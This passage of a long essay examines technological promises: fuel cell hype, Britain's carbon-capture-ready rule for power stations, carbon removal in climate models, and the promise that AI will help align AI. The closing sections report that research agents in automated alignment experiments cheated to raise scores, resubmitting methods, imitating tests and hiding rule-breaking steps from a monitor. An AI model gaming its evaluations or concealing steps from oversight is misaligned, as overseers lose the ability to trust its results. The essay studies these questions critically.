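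The fuel cell research shows why the proposal to follow claims for longer is right. A researcher who stopped reading in 2001 would have described a triumph, and one relying only on newspapers from 2003 might have missed that the companies were still working on fuel cells.

A more contentious claim is that analysts can judge which promises are likelier to come true before the outcome is known. Other scholars, including van Lente, have held that people can tell hype from substance only afterwards. Pollock and Williams concede that nobody has yet shown how far tamed hype changes companies' decisions. The analysts have also missed badly at times. They underestimated the smartphone, for example, and Gartner now tells new staff to "remember the smartphone". Their judgement is easier to test than the curve itself, because Gartner also estimates how many years each technology needs to reach the plateau.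 Anyone with the old charts could check how many of the 2006 estimates had come true ten years later. The best test would compare the estimates with a simple rule, such as assuming that every technology takes ten years, because an expert who can't beat that rule adds little.

### Who answers for the disappointment

Joly objects to the hype cycle because nobody takes responsibility for a disappointment that everyone considers natural. Gartner's analysts do describe the cycle as natural. Linden and Fenn called the pattern of excitement and disillusionment "inevitable" and attributed it to human nature, which stays the same whatever the technology. Fenn later described hype cycles as something that "occurs naturally in the wild".

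A manufacturer who had promised fuel cell heaters for 2001 could, if asked about them in 2003, reply that fuel cells had entered the hype cycle's trough, as every technology does. This apparent explanation leaves out who chose the date, what the heaters cost at the time and whether anyone in the company thought the date realistic. It also suggests that recovery is coming, because the line on the standard chart always climbs out of the trough. A manager in difficulties can therefore present bad results as a sign that better ones are due.

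In the curve's defence, Fenn told Pollock and Williams that it was an "adopter beware" message when it first came out. Linden and Fenn advised companies not to buy a technology just because it was fashionable, or ignore one just because it had gone out of fashion. They thought only strategically important technologies were worth buying before the trough, and they recommended other methods for ranking a company's own options. A familiar picture also helps an engineer explain to an excited director why the company should wait.

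This is a fair defence of Gartner, whose clients are mainly buyers, but it doesn't answer Joly, who is concerned with the people making the promises. Buyers who expect exaggeration can protect themselves by discounting everything they hear. But they then discount honest suppliers' claims too, which puts more pressure on suppliers to exaggerate. Taxpayers and householders don't get Gartner's advice at all. It would help if the funders of a technology recorded each promise, its date and who made it. In May 2001, for example, the Süddeutsche Zeitung reported a forecast that fuel cell heaters would compete on price in three to four years. A ministry that had recorded this forecast could have asked in 2005 what had gone wrong, and considered the answer when the same people next applied for money.

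### What a boom leaves behind

Defenders of hype often say that it leaves something useful even when the original promise fails. Their best example is the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, which ruined many investors but left a lot of fibre-optic cable in the ground. Other companies later used the cable cheaply for services its builders had not planned, which was possible because it was durable and could carry anybody's data. A prototype fuel-cell heater that lasts two years is worth much less to anyone else.

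The fuel cell boom left behind mostly people, test results and organisations, some of which may have been valuable later. An electrolyser, the machine that makes hydrogen from water, is close to a fuel cell running in reverse, so an engineer who knows one can learn the other fairly quickly. Hydrogen did come back into favour. Ohlendorf, Löhr and Markard (2023), in *Actors in Multi-Sector Transitions*, analysed 179 German newspaper articles from 2016 to 2020 and found a wide range of organisations speaking well of it, including many established industrial companies. By then governments were adopting targets for net-zero emissions, so a steel or gas company might have become interested in hydrogen even without the earlier boom. Tracing where the engineers from the closed projects went would help to show whether the boom contributed.

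The home heater turned out to be possible. Japanese companies began selling one in 2009, with government subsidies, and had sold more than 300,000 by about 2019. But Japan had its own research programme, so these sales don't prove that the German enthusiasm was worth what it cost.

Any benefit has to be weighed against what the same money and people could have done elsewhere. Ruef and Markard reported that by 2005 some specialists worried that continuing faith in fuel cells was drawing resources away from other machines that produce heat and electricity together about as efficiently. In transport, the rival was the battery. *Tentative governing of fuel cell innovation in a dynamic network of expectations* (2019) describes how those steering fuel cell policy had to adapt as expectations for battery cars rose.

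The opposite worry is that disappointment deprives good work of support. Stationary fuel cells are a mild counterexample, at least for the first few years after 2001. But the cancelled projects are hard to judge from outside. In 2002, just as the newspapers were losing interest, Siemens and several utilities gave up a plan to combine a large fuel cell with a small gas turbine. According to Ruef and Markard's 2010 article, the partners stopped because nobody sold a turbine that small, though the timing makes the decision look like a result of the disappointment.

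To find out how much sound work is lost, someone would have to compare how many proposals received money just before and just after a collapse in enthusiasm, using proposals that reviewers had rated equally. The hype cycle can't replace that comparison because its vertical axis records attention or expectations, not the number of trained engineers or the value of a project that lost its funding. A fall in enthusiasm is also a poor guide to a technology's prospects. Between 1992 and 2017, German newspapers went through hype and disillusionment over wind power, solar panels and biogas as well, and all three now supply electricity on a large scale.

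## Carbon capture and power plants built on a promise

When a company failed to deliver the fuel cell heater it had promised, its customers kept their existing boilers. A promise to clean up pollution later can do more harm, because officials may let companies pollute in the meantime. Britain took this risk in 2009, when it allowed large power stations to be built only if there was a prospect of capturing their carbon later.

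Carbon capture and storage separates carbon dioxide from the other gases at a power station or factory. The operator then compresses it and sends it by pipeline or ship to a store deep underground, such as an old gas field. Scott, Gilfillan and colleagues (2013) point out in *Last chance for carbon capture and storage* that the process takes energy, so a station with capture has to burn more fuel to sell the same amount of electricity.

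Haszeldine, Singh and Sweetman (2008), in *Is Britain Ready for Carbon Capture and Storage?*, wrote that carbon capture equipment could catch up to 95 per cent of a power station's carbon dioxide and cut the world's power emissions by 28 per cent by 2050. Other industries had used all the parts for decades, but nobody had combined them for this purpose. Chalmers (2010) called in an engineering journal for urgent action so that companies could build proven designs in large numbers from about 2020.

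Energy companies wanted to build new stations before then, and those stations could still be running in the 2040s. Parliament had set a target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 80 per cent by 2050.

### What applicants had to show

The Department of Energy and Climate Change (DECC) explained its answer in *Carbon Capture Readiness (CCR)* (2009). An EU directive already required developers to study whether they could add capture later and, if they could, to set land aside. The British government went further and refused consent to any station that failed the tests. The rule covered new fossil-fuel stations of 300 megawatts or more in England and Wales. Applicants had to show five things:

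- They had enough space. For a gas station of about 500 megawatts, the guidance gave 23,800 square metres for the generating equipment and 37,500 for one common type of capture equipment, so the empty plot could be larger than the station.
- They could add their chosen capture technology to the station, with no known technical barrier.
- A suitable store existed offshore. The simplest way to show this was to mark an area of the North Sea or Morecambe Bay on a map and name two fields in it that a government study had listed as suitable.
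- They could get the carbon dioxide there. They had to draw a corridor up to a kilometre wide for the first 10 kilometres of pipeline, and up to 10 kilometres wide from there to the coast.
- Capture was likely to become affordable within the station's lifetime.

For the last test, DECC suggested comparing the cost of electricity with and without capture at different carbon prices. Suppose capture adds 35 pounds to the cost of a megawatt-hour and prevents the emission of 0.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide. It pays for itself once emitting a tonne costs more than about 117 pounds. Applicants had to argue that the carbon price would reach that level while the station was still running, and nobody in 2010 could refute a forecast for 2035. They could also use the costs they expected "once the technology is proven and the equipment is available from supply industry", so a test of whether capture would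 become affordable let them assume that the technology would mature.

### What they did not have to do

The rule set no date for adding capture. An operator could later choose another technology, pipeline route or storage site. It needed a separate consent before installing any capture equipment. Once the station was running, the operator had to report every two years on whether capture was still technically feasible. If it no longer was, the operator had to explain why but had not broken the terms of the station's consent. Nobody had to repeat the economic assessment, because developers don't control carbon prices or exchange rates.

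Operators could, however, face legal action if they gave up control of the land set aside for carbon capture. They had to be able to clear it within two years, and the guidance warned them not to let it become a wildlife reserve through neglect. The promise of carbon capture had become a requirement, as van Lente's theory predicts, but the rule was to keep land available next to the power station rather than to capture carbon.

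DECC had sensible reasons for much of this. Nobody had shown capture working at commercial scale, and an operator tied to a 2009 design might have had to install worse equipment than was on sale in 2025. The department called the rule an interim measure. But a developer could not build a national pipeline network, and the rule did not oblige the government to build one either, so neither would have broken a commitment if capture never came.

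### Stations of 299.9 megawatts

Figures for the total capacity that officials approved under the rule are hard to find. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Decarbonisation Readiness* (2023), an assessment of plans to replace the rule, reports that only two to four projects a year had needed a capture assessment since 2018. Many developers had stayed below the 300-megawatt threshold. About 6 gigawatts of new gas capacity had won long-term contracts under a scheme that pays power stations to be available, and about three quarters of it came from units below that size. In one auction, seven units with capacities between 299 and 299.9 megawatts made up about a quarter of the new gas capacity that qualified to bid.

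The cost of the assessment is unlikely to explain this, since the department estimated it at only 25,000 to 35,000 pounds for a large project. The department thought these developers probably could not pass the tests. Stations that run only when demand peaks often use simple turbines that start quickly. Adding capture to those is expensive, and a station with capture can't change its output as fast. So the rule was strict enough that developers avoided it, and the stations that did so were often the ones least likely ever to capture their emissions.

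In October 2024, fifteen years after the capture-ready rule began, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero wrote in *Decarbonisation Readiness*, its response to a public consultation, that Britain's first power station with carbon capture was "not yet operational". So none of the stations approved as capture ready had added capture by then.

Carbon capture equipment can work on an existing power station. Operators added it to a coal unit at Boundary Dam in Canada in 2014 and to another at Petra Nova in Texas about two years later. Both projects received public money and sold carbon dioxide to oil producers, who pump it underground to force out more oil.

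### Two cancelled competitions

The British government twice tried to fund a first carbon capture project. It opened a competition in 2007 and later offered up to a billion pounds, but by 2011 only one bid remained, for the Longannet coal power station in Scotland. The government and the companies could not agree on a way to build the project for that money, and the competition ended in October 2011. A second competition, also offering a billion pounds, began in 2012. The finalists were a gas-fired power station at Peterhead and a new coal power station in Yorkshire. In November 2015, shortly before final bids were due, the government withdrew the money.

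While the competitions were running, officials continued to assess new stations as capture ready. Each cancellation made it less likely that those stations would add capture on time, but it didn't affect the consents they already had. A rule could have paused new consents after a cancellation until the government had another plan for a first project.

In December 2024, the energy companies BP and Equinor committed to building Net Zero Teesside Power, a gas-fired power station of about 740 megawatts in north-east England, with a long-term government contract. They expected it to begin operating in 2028. The station will capture carbon from the start, so even if it works well, it will not show that owners of capture-ready stations will pay to convert them.

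### Insurance or a bet

Markusson and Haszeldine (2010) report in *'Capture ready' regulation of fossil fuel power plants* that the government used the term "capture ready" in licensing power stations for a few years before defining it. They asked whether the policy could reconcile the legal duty to cut emissions with companies' interest in new fossil-fuel stations. Supporters had presented the policy as insurance against lock-in to high emissions, but the article's subtitle calls it a bet on "promises of future technology". Haszeldine himself had made the case for carbon capture two years earlier.

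"Bet" seems a better word than "insurance". Insurance pays out when something goes wrong, whereas a capture-ready station helps the climate only if things go right and capture becomes cheap enough. Suppose a station will run steadily for 25 years, with a 30 per cent chance that its owner will add equipment after ten years that captures 90 per cent of its emissions. On average, such a station will emit only about 16 per cent less over its lifetime than one that never adds capture. An official who approves it as if it were nearly clean is greatly overestimating the emissions it will save.

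The rule's defenders were thinking of stations that companies would build anyway. Researchers at UKERC, a British energy research centre, called capture-ready design a very important way to ensure that owners could convert their stations later. A study for the UK government found a realistic business case for it, because a ready station is less likely to become worthless if carbon prices rise. Readiness was also cheap. In the case studies that the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero looked at in 2023, the extra land cost less than 0.5 per cent of the total capital cost of adding capture.

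Suppose that leaving room for the equipment costs 2 million pounds, and that adding capture later would cost 50 million more without that room. Leaving room then pays if there is at least a 4 per cent chance that the owner will add capture. A sceptic could therefore support the rule for the same reason the dairy company sent an engineer to the membrane meeting.

This is a good argument for making stations ready, but it doesn't help decide whether to build them. Ministers have also used readiness to argue for building them. In March 2024 the energy minister, Claire Coutinho, announced plans for new gas power stations and said they were "not at odds" with Britain's climate commitments, according to Argus Media's *UK gov plans to build new gas-fired power plants*. The government expected the stations to be "net zero ready", meaning their owners could connect them to carbon capture or switch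 them to hydrogen. Its main reason for building them was that Britain needed power during long periods with little wind, as The Chemical Engineer's *UK government's energy market reforms overshadowed by call to build new gas* explains. Ministers might have approved the stations for that reason even without any promise of capture, though perhaps fewer of them or with more opposition.

### Removing carbon later, on paper

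Governments have also relied on future remedies in their national targets. In *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (2020), McLaren and Markusson describe five periods of international climate policy, each with its own kind of target and favoured technologies.

| Key event | How policymakers expressed the goal | Technologies they hoped for |
|---|---|---|
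| Rio, 1992 | stable concentrations of greenhouse gases | energy efficiency, forests, nuclear power |
| Kyoto, 1997 | percentage cuts in emissions | efficiency, cleaner fuels, early carbon capture |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air | capture at fossil-fuel stations, then bioenergy with capture |
| Durban and Doha, 2011–12 | a total budget for emissions | bioenergy with capture and other ways to remove carbon dioxide |
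| Paris, 2015 | a limit on the rise in temperature | more removal, by a wider range of methods |

Bioenergy with carbon capture would remove carbon dioxide from the air. Plants absorb the gas as they grow, a power station burns them, and the operator captures the gas and stores it underground. McLaren and Markusson argue that modellers began to rely on this method, even though ordinary carbon capture had hardly got started, because emissions were still rising and they had almost no other way to meet the targets in a model. They expect that technology to reflect sunlight away from the earth could enter the models next, for the same reason.

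Many of these models calculate the cheapest way to meet a target, and they discount future costs, giving them less weight than present ones. Suppose cutting a tonne of emissions today costs 60 pounds and removing a tonne in fifty years will cost 200. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the later cost counts as only about 17 pounds, so the cheapest plan is to wait and remove the tonne later. At 2 per cent it counts as about 74 pounds, so cutting emissions now is cheaper. The choice of rate can therefore affect the result more than any engineering knowledge about removal.

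Assuming that carbon dioxide will be removed later also makes a present target easier to meet. Suppose a country may emit no more than 1,000 million tonnes in total. If its planners assume that 300 million tonnes will be removed after 2050, they can plan to emit 1,300 million. If the removal fails, the country will be 30 per cent over its budget, and it will be too late to make the cuts. Removal assumed in a model requires no commitment from anyone, whereas the developer of a capture-ready station at least had to set aside land.

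The prospect of a later remedy can weaken or delay emissions cuts now, an effect researchers call mitigation deterrence. McLaren and Markusson think that scientists often made these promises in good faith, and that the delay may have become visible only afterwards.

### Did the promises cause the delay?

McLaren and Markusson show fairly convincingly that technological promises kept appearing while governments put off difficult measures, but it is harder to show that the promises caused the delay. They describe models, policies and technologies as shaping one another, admit that the patterns "are not tightly correlated", and take their national examples mostly from Britain. They also call for more research on the link between promises and delay. They say that capture readiness "facilitated" the building of new fossil-fuel stations, but don't estimate how many of these stations companies would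 have built without it.

Other explanations fit much of the same history. Cutting emissions is expensive and often unpopular, so politicians had reasons to delay it and might have found another excuse if nobody had mentioned carbon capture. Targets may also have changed because scientists got better at linking emissions to temperatures. In *A brief history of climate targets and technological promises* (2020), McLaren acknowledges that the changes can look like scientific progress but thinks this is not the whole explanation.

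Britain also fits poorly with the claim that promises replace action, because greenhouse gas emissions from its power sector fell by 73 per cent between 1990 and 2021, according to the National Audit Office's *Decarbonising the power sector* (2023). Carbon capture contributed nothing to this fall, but replacing coal with gas did. McLaren and Markusson count fuel switching among the earlier technological promises, so that promise was at least partly kept. The switch to gas also left Britain dependent on it for about 41 per cent of its electricity in 2021, which is why carbon capture still matters there.

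The best evidence for deterrence would be a case in which advisers gave a government two plans, one with later carbon removal and one without, and ministers chose the looser target because of the promised removal. Researchers could also study what governments did when a promised technology suffered a setback. If ministers had been counting on carbon capture, they should have tightened other policies after the competition failed in 2015. If they did not, either they had never relied on capture or they were willing to miss the target.

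Carbon removal would still be useful even if the promise of it were proven to discourage emissions cuts. Scott and colleagues wrote in 2013 that there was not yet an alternative to carbon capture for emissions from steel, cement and fertiliser production. The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, concluded in 2022 that some removal is unavoidable if the world is to reach net zero, because a few sources of emissions will be very hard to eliminate. The sensible response is to develop removal without letting promised future removal replace cuts today. Governments could do this by setting separate targets for cuts and removal, so that a forecast of more removal in 2060 would not allow anyone to emit more in 2030.

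### The 2026 version

England has replaced the capture-ready rule with a broader one called decarbonisation readiness. It applies to permit applications submitted from 28 February 2026, according to the Environment Agency's *Decarbonisation readiness in environmental permit applications*, while Wales keeps the old rule. The 300-megawatt threshold has gone, so developers can no longer avoid the rule by keeping a plant at 299.9 megawatts. The rule also covers major refurbishments and stations that burn biomass or waste, though some plants, such as back-up generators, are exempt. Operators can plan to switch to hydrogen instead of adding capture.

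The government also closed a loophole. Many abandoned projects already had planning consent, so developers could have revived them to escape a new planning rule. Officials therefore moved the tests to the environmental permit, which those projects would still need.

In other ways the new rule is more lenient. Operators can at first self-certify that conversion will be affordable and that they will have access to hydrogen or to carbon dioxide pipelines and storage. These parts of the promise have caused the most trouble since 2009. The government argued that hydrogen and carbon capture were still immature and that it could tighten the tests later, with a review at least every five years. It also dropped a plan to define "fully decarbonised", partly because no British power station with capture was running yet. Some respondents to the consultation doubted that readiness would lead to any conversions.

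The government's own scenarios partly support that doubt. The 2023 assessment cited illustrative scenarios for 2050 with 13 to 23 gigawatts of capacity using carbon capture and 20 to 26 using hydrogen, but also 55 to 105 gigawatts burning natural gas, compared with about 40 gigawatts today. Most of those natural gas plants would run for only a few hours a year. If these scenarios are roughly right, many of the "ready" stations will never convert.

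### Tying permission to delivery

Britain had already tried a stricter condition for coal. From 2009 the government required any new coal station in England and Wales to capture the emissions from at least 300 megawatts of its output as soon as it opened. Nobody built one, though the condition may not have been decisive, because the recession had reduced demand for electricity and coal projects faced strong protests. But a company that had to capture some of its emissions from the first day had much more reason to ask whether the technology would work than one that only had to set aside land for it.

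A weaker version would let a gas-fired power plant open without capture but require its owner to pay a deposit, refundable if the owner added capture by an agreed date. A large deposit might discourage companies from building plants the country needs, while companies would treat a small one as just another fee. The government would also have to return the money if it failed to provide a pipeline, since the owner can't be responsible for that.

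Limiting how much a power station runs may be more practical. A 500-megawatt gas-fired station running at an average of 80 per cent of its maximum output emits about 1.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, assuming 0.35 tonnes per megawatt-hour. At 5 per cent it emits about 77,000 tonnes, less than it would at 80 per cent with equipment that captured 90 per cent of its carbon dioxide. A permit could, for example, allow the station to run freely until 2035, and only as a reserve after that unless the owner had added capture. This would limit emissions even if the technology never became available, provided that cleaner sources supplied the rest of the electricity.

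Ministers have told the UK Parliament that gas without capture will supply no more than 5 per cent of Great Britain's electricity in a typical year by 2030. The UK government's *Capacity market consultation government response* also requires new and substantially refurbished stations in the 2026 auction to have a credible plan for conversion before they start operating. But the 5 per cent figure applies to the whole system, and a conversion plan does not by itself limit a station's emissions. A limit in each station's permit would make the owner responsible for meeting it. A government short of electricity would still be tempted to lift the limit, so it should have to publish every exception and the extra emissions.

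## What the promise that AI will align AI has set in motion

Britain approved gas-fired power stations hoping that somebody would later make carbon capture affordable. Companies developing artificial intelligence (AI) are also building systems before they know how to make later ones safe, and some hope that AI will help them find out. Their problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Developers can correct a chatbot when they recognise its mistakes, but it is harder to see how they could correct a system that understands its work much better than they do.

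The promise that AI will align AI has a strong form, in which AI systems will solve the alignment problem even for successors far more capable than people. Most researchers who defend the idea prefer a conditional form, in which AI systems can do a growing share of the research provided that people can check it. This is usually called automated alignment. A company that believes the strong form can keep building more capable systems because it expects AI's ability to solve the problem to improve along with the danger, while one that accepts only the conditional form has reason to stop when it can no longer check the research.

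### From Leike's plan to Superalignment

In 2022 Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed building an AI system that was about as good as human experts at alignment research and aligned well enough to be used for it. The system would then help align more capable ones. This was a more modest goal than solving alignment completely.

Leike argued that people might never find a complete solution to alignment by themselves, but that recognising a good idea is often easier than having one. A model could propose a million ideas, and experts could look for the best. He also thought that the field had more ideas than people to pursue them. Automating the work would let an organisation make progress by adding computing power.

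The plan fails if people cannot tell a good proposal from a bad one, even with AI to help them. Leike answered that proposals from human researchers would then face the same problem. He also acknowledged that a system able to do alignment research might be very similar to one that speeds up AI in general, so AI could become more capable faster than it became safer. But he expected companies to automate the rest of AI research anyway, in which case his plan would make little difference to the pace.

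OpenAI publicly committed itself to a version of this plan on 5 July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever announced a team that would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". According to AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team would first make this researcher trustworthy, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI wanted to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years, by July 2027. That is close to the strong form of the promise, although OpenAI added that it might not succeed.

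The announcement also set three requirements. The team had to find a way to train models on tasks that people struggle to judge, using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems. It had to automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside a model. And it had to deliberately train some misaligned models and confirm that its methods caught them. None of these requirements had a pass mark like the 40 megapascals that the research council demanded of the chemist's binder. But according to a footnote, solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that it was solved, so OpenAI could not declare success alone.

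Sutskever made the project his main research focus, and most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The company also invited applications from machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment.

### What happened to the 20 per cent

OpenAI backed the promise with "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Leike called this "not a small amount" at the time, AIwire reported, but the wording could mean very different amounts.

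A source quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the total in the last. Suppose OpenAI had secured 1,000 chips by July 2023. The team would have had 200 chips throughout on the first reading and 50 on the second. The pledge also covered only what OpenAI had secured "to date". If the company doubled its stock of chips every year, 200 chips would be 2.5 per cent of the total by the start of the fourth year.

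About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 per cent of the July 2023 compute, and that managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. They spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. After resigning in May 2024, Leike partly supported their account, writing under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

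This is good evidence that the team was short of compute, but it doesn't quite show how much compute OpenAI devoted to the problem. OpenAI pledged the compute to aligning superintelligence, and its announcement said that many teams would contribute. It could therefore have counted chips used by other groups toward the pledge, though nobody could have checked this unless it published an account of them. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent of compute but doesn't say which year's total it means.

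The sources also disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. The team suffered because its main champion had lost his influence, if the five are right, or because OpenAI never budgeted for its pledge, if the other source is.

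Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. According to Holmes's *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, OpenAI said it had moved them into its wider research organisation so that they would not work in isolation. The case for this is reasonable, since people who study model safety benefit from working with those who build the models. But without a separate team, it became much harder to tell whether the promised compute was still going to alignment.

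*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes new monitoring of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) at the company. This monitoring is useful, but compute used to watch today's agents does not fulfil the 2023 pledge of 20 per cent, which was for research on aligning superintelligence.

Companies can also easily move chips from one use to another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company restricted work on its most capable class of models for security reasons. The number of processors assigned to those models fell by 59.2 per cent in the following week, and other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. A pledge of compute therefore means little unless somebody records how the compute is used.

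### Where the work went

Spending is harder to trace after 2024, because companies do most of this work themselves and need not account for it separately. OpenAI's figures on AI agents, for example, cover its whole research organisation and do not separate out alignment. The British government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a grant programme, in 2025, but it supports many kinds of alignment research, including work that people do without AI agents. Any total for automated alignment would also depend on which projects people label that way, as totals for nanotechnology did, since a researcher who already uses an AI agent to write code could start describing the same project as automated alignment.

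The experiments are easier to trace than the funding. Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, a rival company that makes the Claude models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026), which came out of an Anthropic fellowship programme, describes an agent that retrains models to reduce failures such as political bias.

A month later, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reported a test of whether language models could help to align themselves. Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. The Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up to do this kind of research, had published a paper on the same problem in December 2023, and the research continued after the team was disbanded.

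Anthropic concluded in its technical report that automated research is already practical for problems whose outcomes a computer can grade. The agents also cheated to raise their scores, in ways the researchers had not anticipated. The researchers expect the main bottleneck to shift from having ideas and running experiments to designing good tests. A promise limited to problems a computer can grade is narrower than the one made in 2023, because much of alignment has no agreed way to grade the outcome.

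### The research intern

OpenAI's best-known recent targets are for AI research in general. In October 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that AI systems would be able to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, according to The Information.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first target, an automated research intern. It defined this as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* noted that the claim came a day after OpenAI acknowledged another incident of misalignment.

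OpenAI published some evidence, all from its own measurements. By mid-August, its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay. Agents in the research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that runs for eight hours and produces nothing useful still adds a full day to the count.

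Success rates are more informative. OpenAI said they had generally risen between January and July, but people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An AI system classified the outcomes, and the company left out uncertain cases. An intern also needs help, so these figures are compatible with OpenAI's claim. But the post gives no success rate below which OpenAI would have failed, so people outside the company cannot check whether it met its target in the way that a customer could check a 64-megabit memory chip.

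OpenAI's target for March 2028 is an "automated AI researcher" that would advance both deep learning (the technique behind current AI) and alignment. OpenAI argues that such a system could also be an alignment researcher. It may have the skills for both, but the two kinds of research can progress at different rates. A company can often see within days whether a new training method makes a model better at mathematics, but it may take much longer to learn whether a model that behaved well in tests will behave well elsewhere. OpenAI could therefore meet its target through faster progress on capabilities alone.

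In 2023 OpenAI planned to build an alignment researcher and set a date for solving alignment. In a 2026 post, it described a plan to build a general researcher that could also work on alignment, but gave no separate date for alignment. It acknowledged that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, while keeping those systems aligned.

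Anthropic also made a forecast about AI research in general in the document it filed before selling shares to the public. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #193*, the company wrote that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Investors may take this as a promise and regulators as a warning, but it gives neither group a reason to expect that alignment research will keep up.

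### Ten failures, five agents and 28 people

The most detailed evidence for the conditional promise comes from an experiment that Anthropic announced on 28 August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that public tests measure. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small, freely available model to misbehave less.

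Other agents first surveyed the existing research. Each of the five agents then chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it could not change its reasons afterwards. A monitor, also running on Claude, read the code and rejected methods that copied a stronger model's behaviour or used the test questions. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the model and posted the result for all five agents to see. The agents continued for up to 48 hours, and for nine of the ten failures they tried about 150 to 220 methods.

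Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score each method closed. A method that raises a model's score from 40 to 70 out of 100 closes half the gap. For each failure, they combined the results of three to five tests using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on even one test. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third therefore scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 53 per cent.

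| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the winning method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | exploits a scoring rule instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | says things it has internally marked as false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | lets a person's group determine its answer | 60% |
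| Privacy violation | reveals personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In Petri, an automated audit that uses simulated conversations to provoke bad behaviour, the retrained models did better on almost every failure. These checks make it unlikely that the agents had merely learned to pass particular tests. But the results were uneven, and almost three quarters of the gap remained for sycophancy.

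For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of those failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average.

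Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the people had a serious disadvantage because they could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents could try again about 150 times. Taking the highest of 150 scores also rewards luck. If all the methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 5 points, the best score would be about 13 points too high.

The size of the agents' advantage on deception depends on whether average or best results are compared. Anthropic's announcement, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average across several runs, while the ideas of six human researchers averaged 20 per cent. But the agents' best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human one, which must therefore have closed roughly 60 to 70 per cent. The experiment is stronger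 evidence that agents can produce good methods cheaply than that they are better researchers.

The agents' clearest advantage is cost. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in fees for using Claude, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person working eight hours, though this leaves out the cost of the chips that trained the models. A fairer comparison would give people and agents the same total budget and let both revise their ideas.

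Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference, but all of them began by reading human research, so this doesn't mean that they could do without it. Anthropic reports that 98 per cent of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy used a single published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

The agents also sometimes tried to cheat. A monitor found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 cases, and the researchers excluded them. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others built training data that imitated the tests, or concealed a step that broke the rules. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning, but warns that later models may not.

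### A weaker model trains a stronger one

A smaller trial came closer to the original promise. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours retraining an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Its retraining closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker, scoring 156 against 158 on an index of general ability. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether people, or systems like today's, could align something far more capable than themselves.

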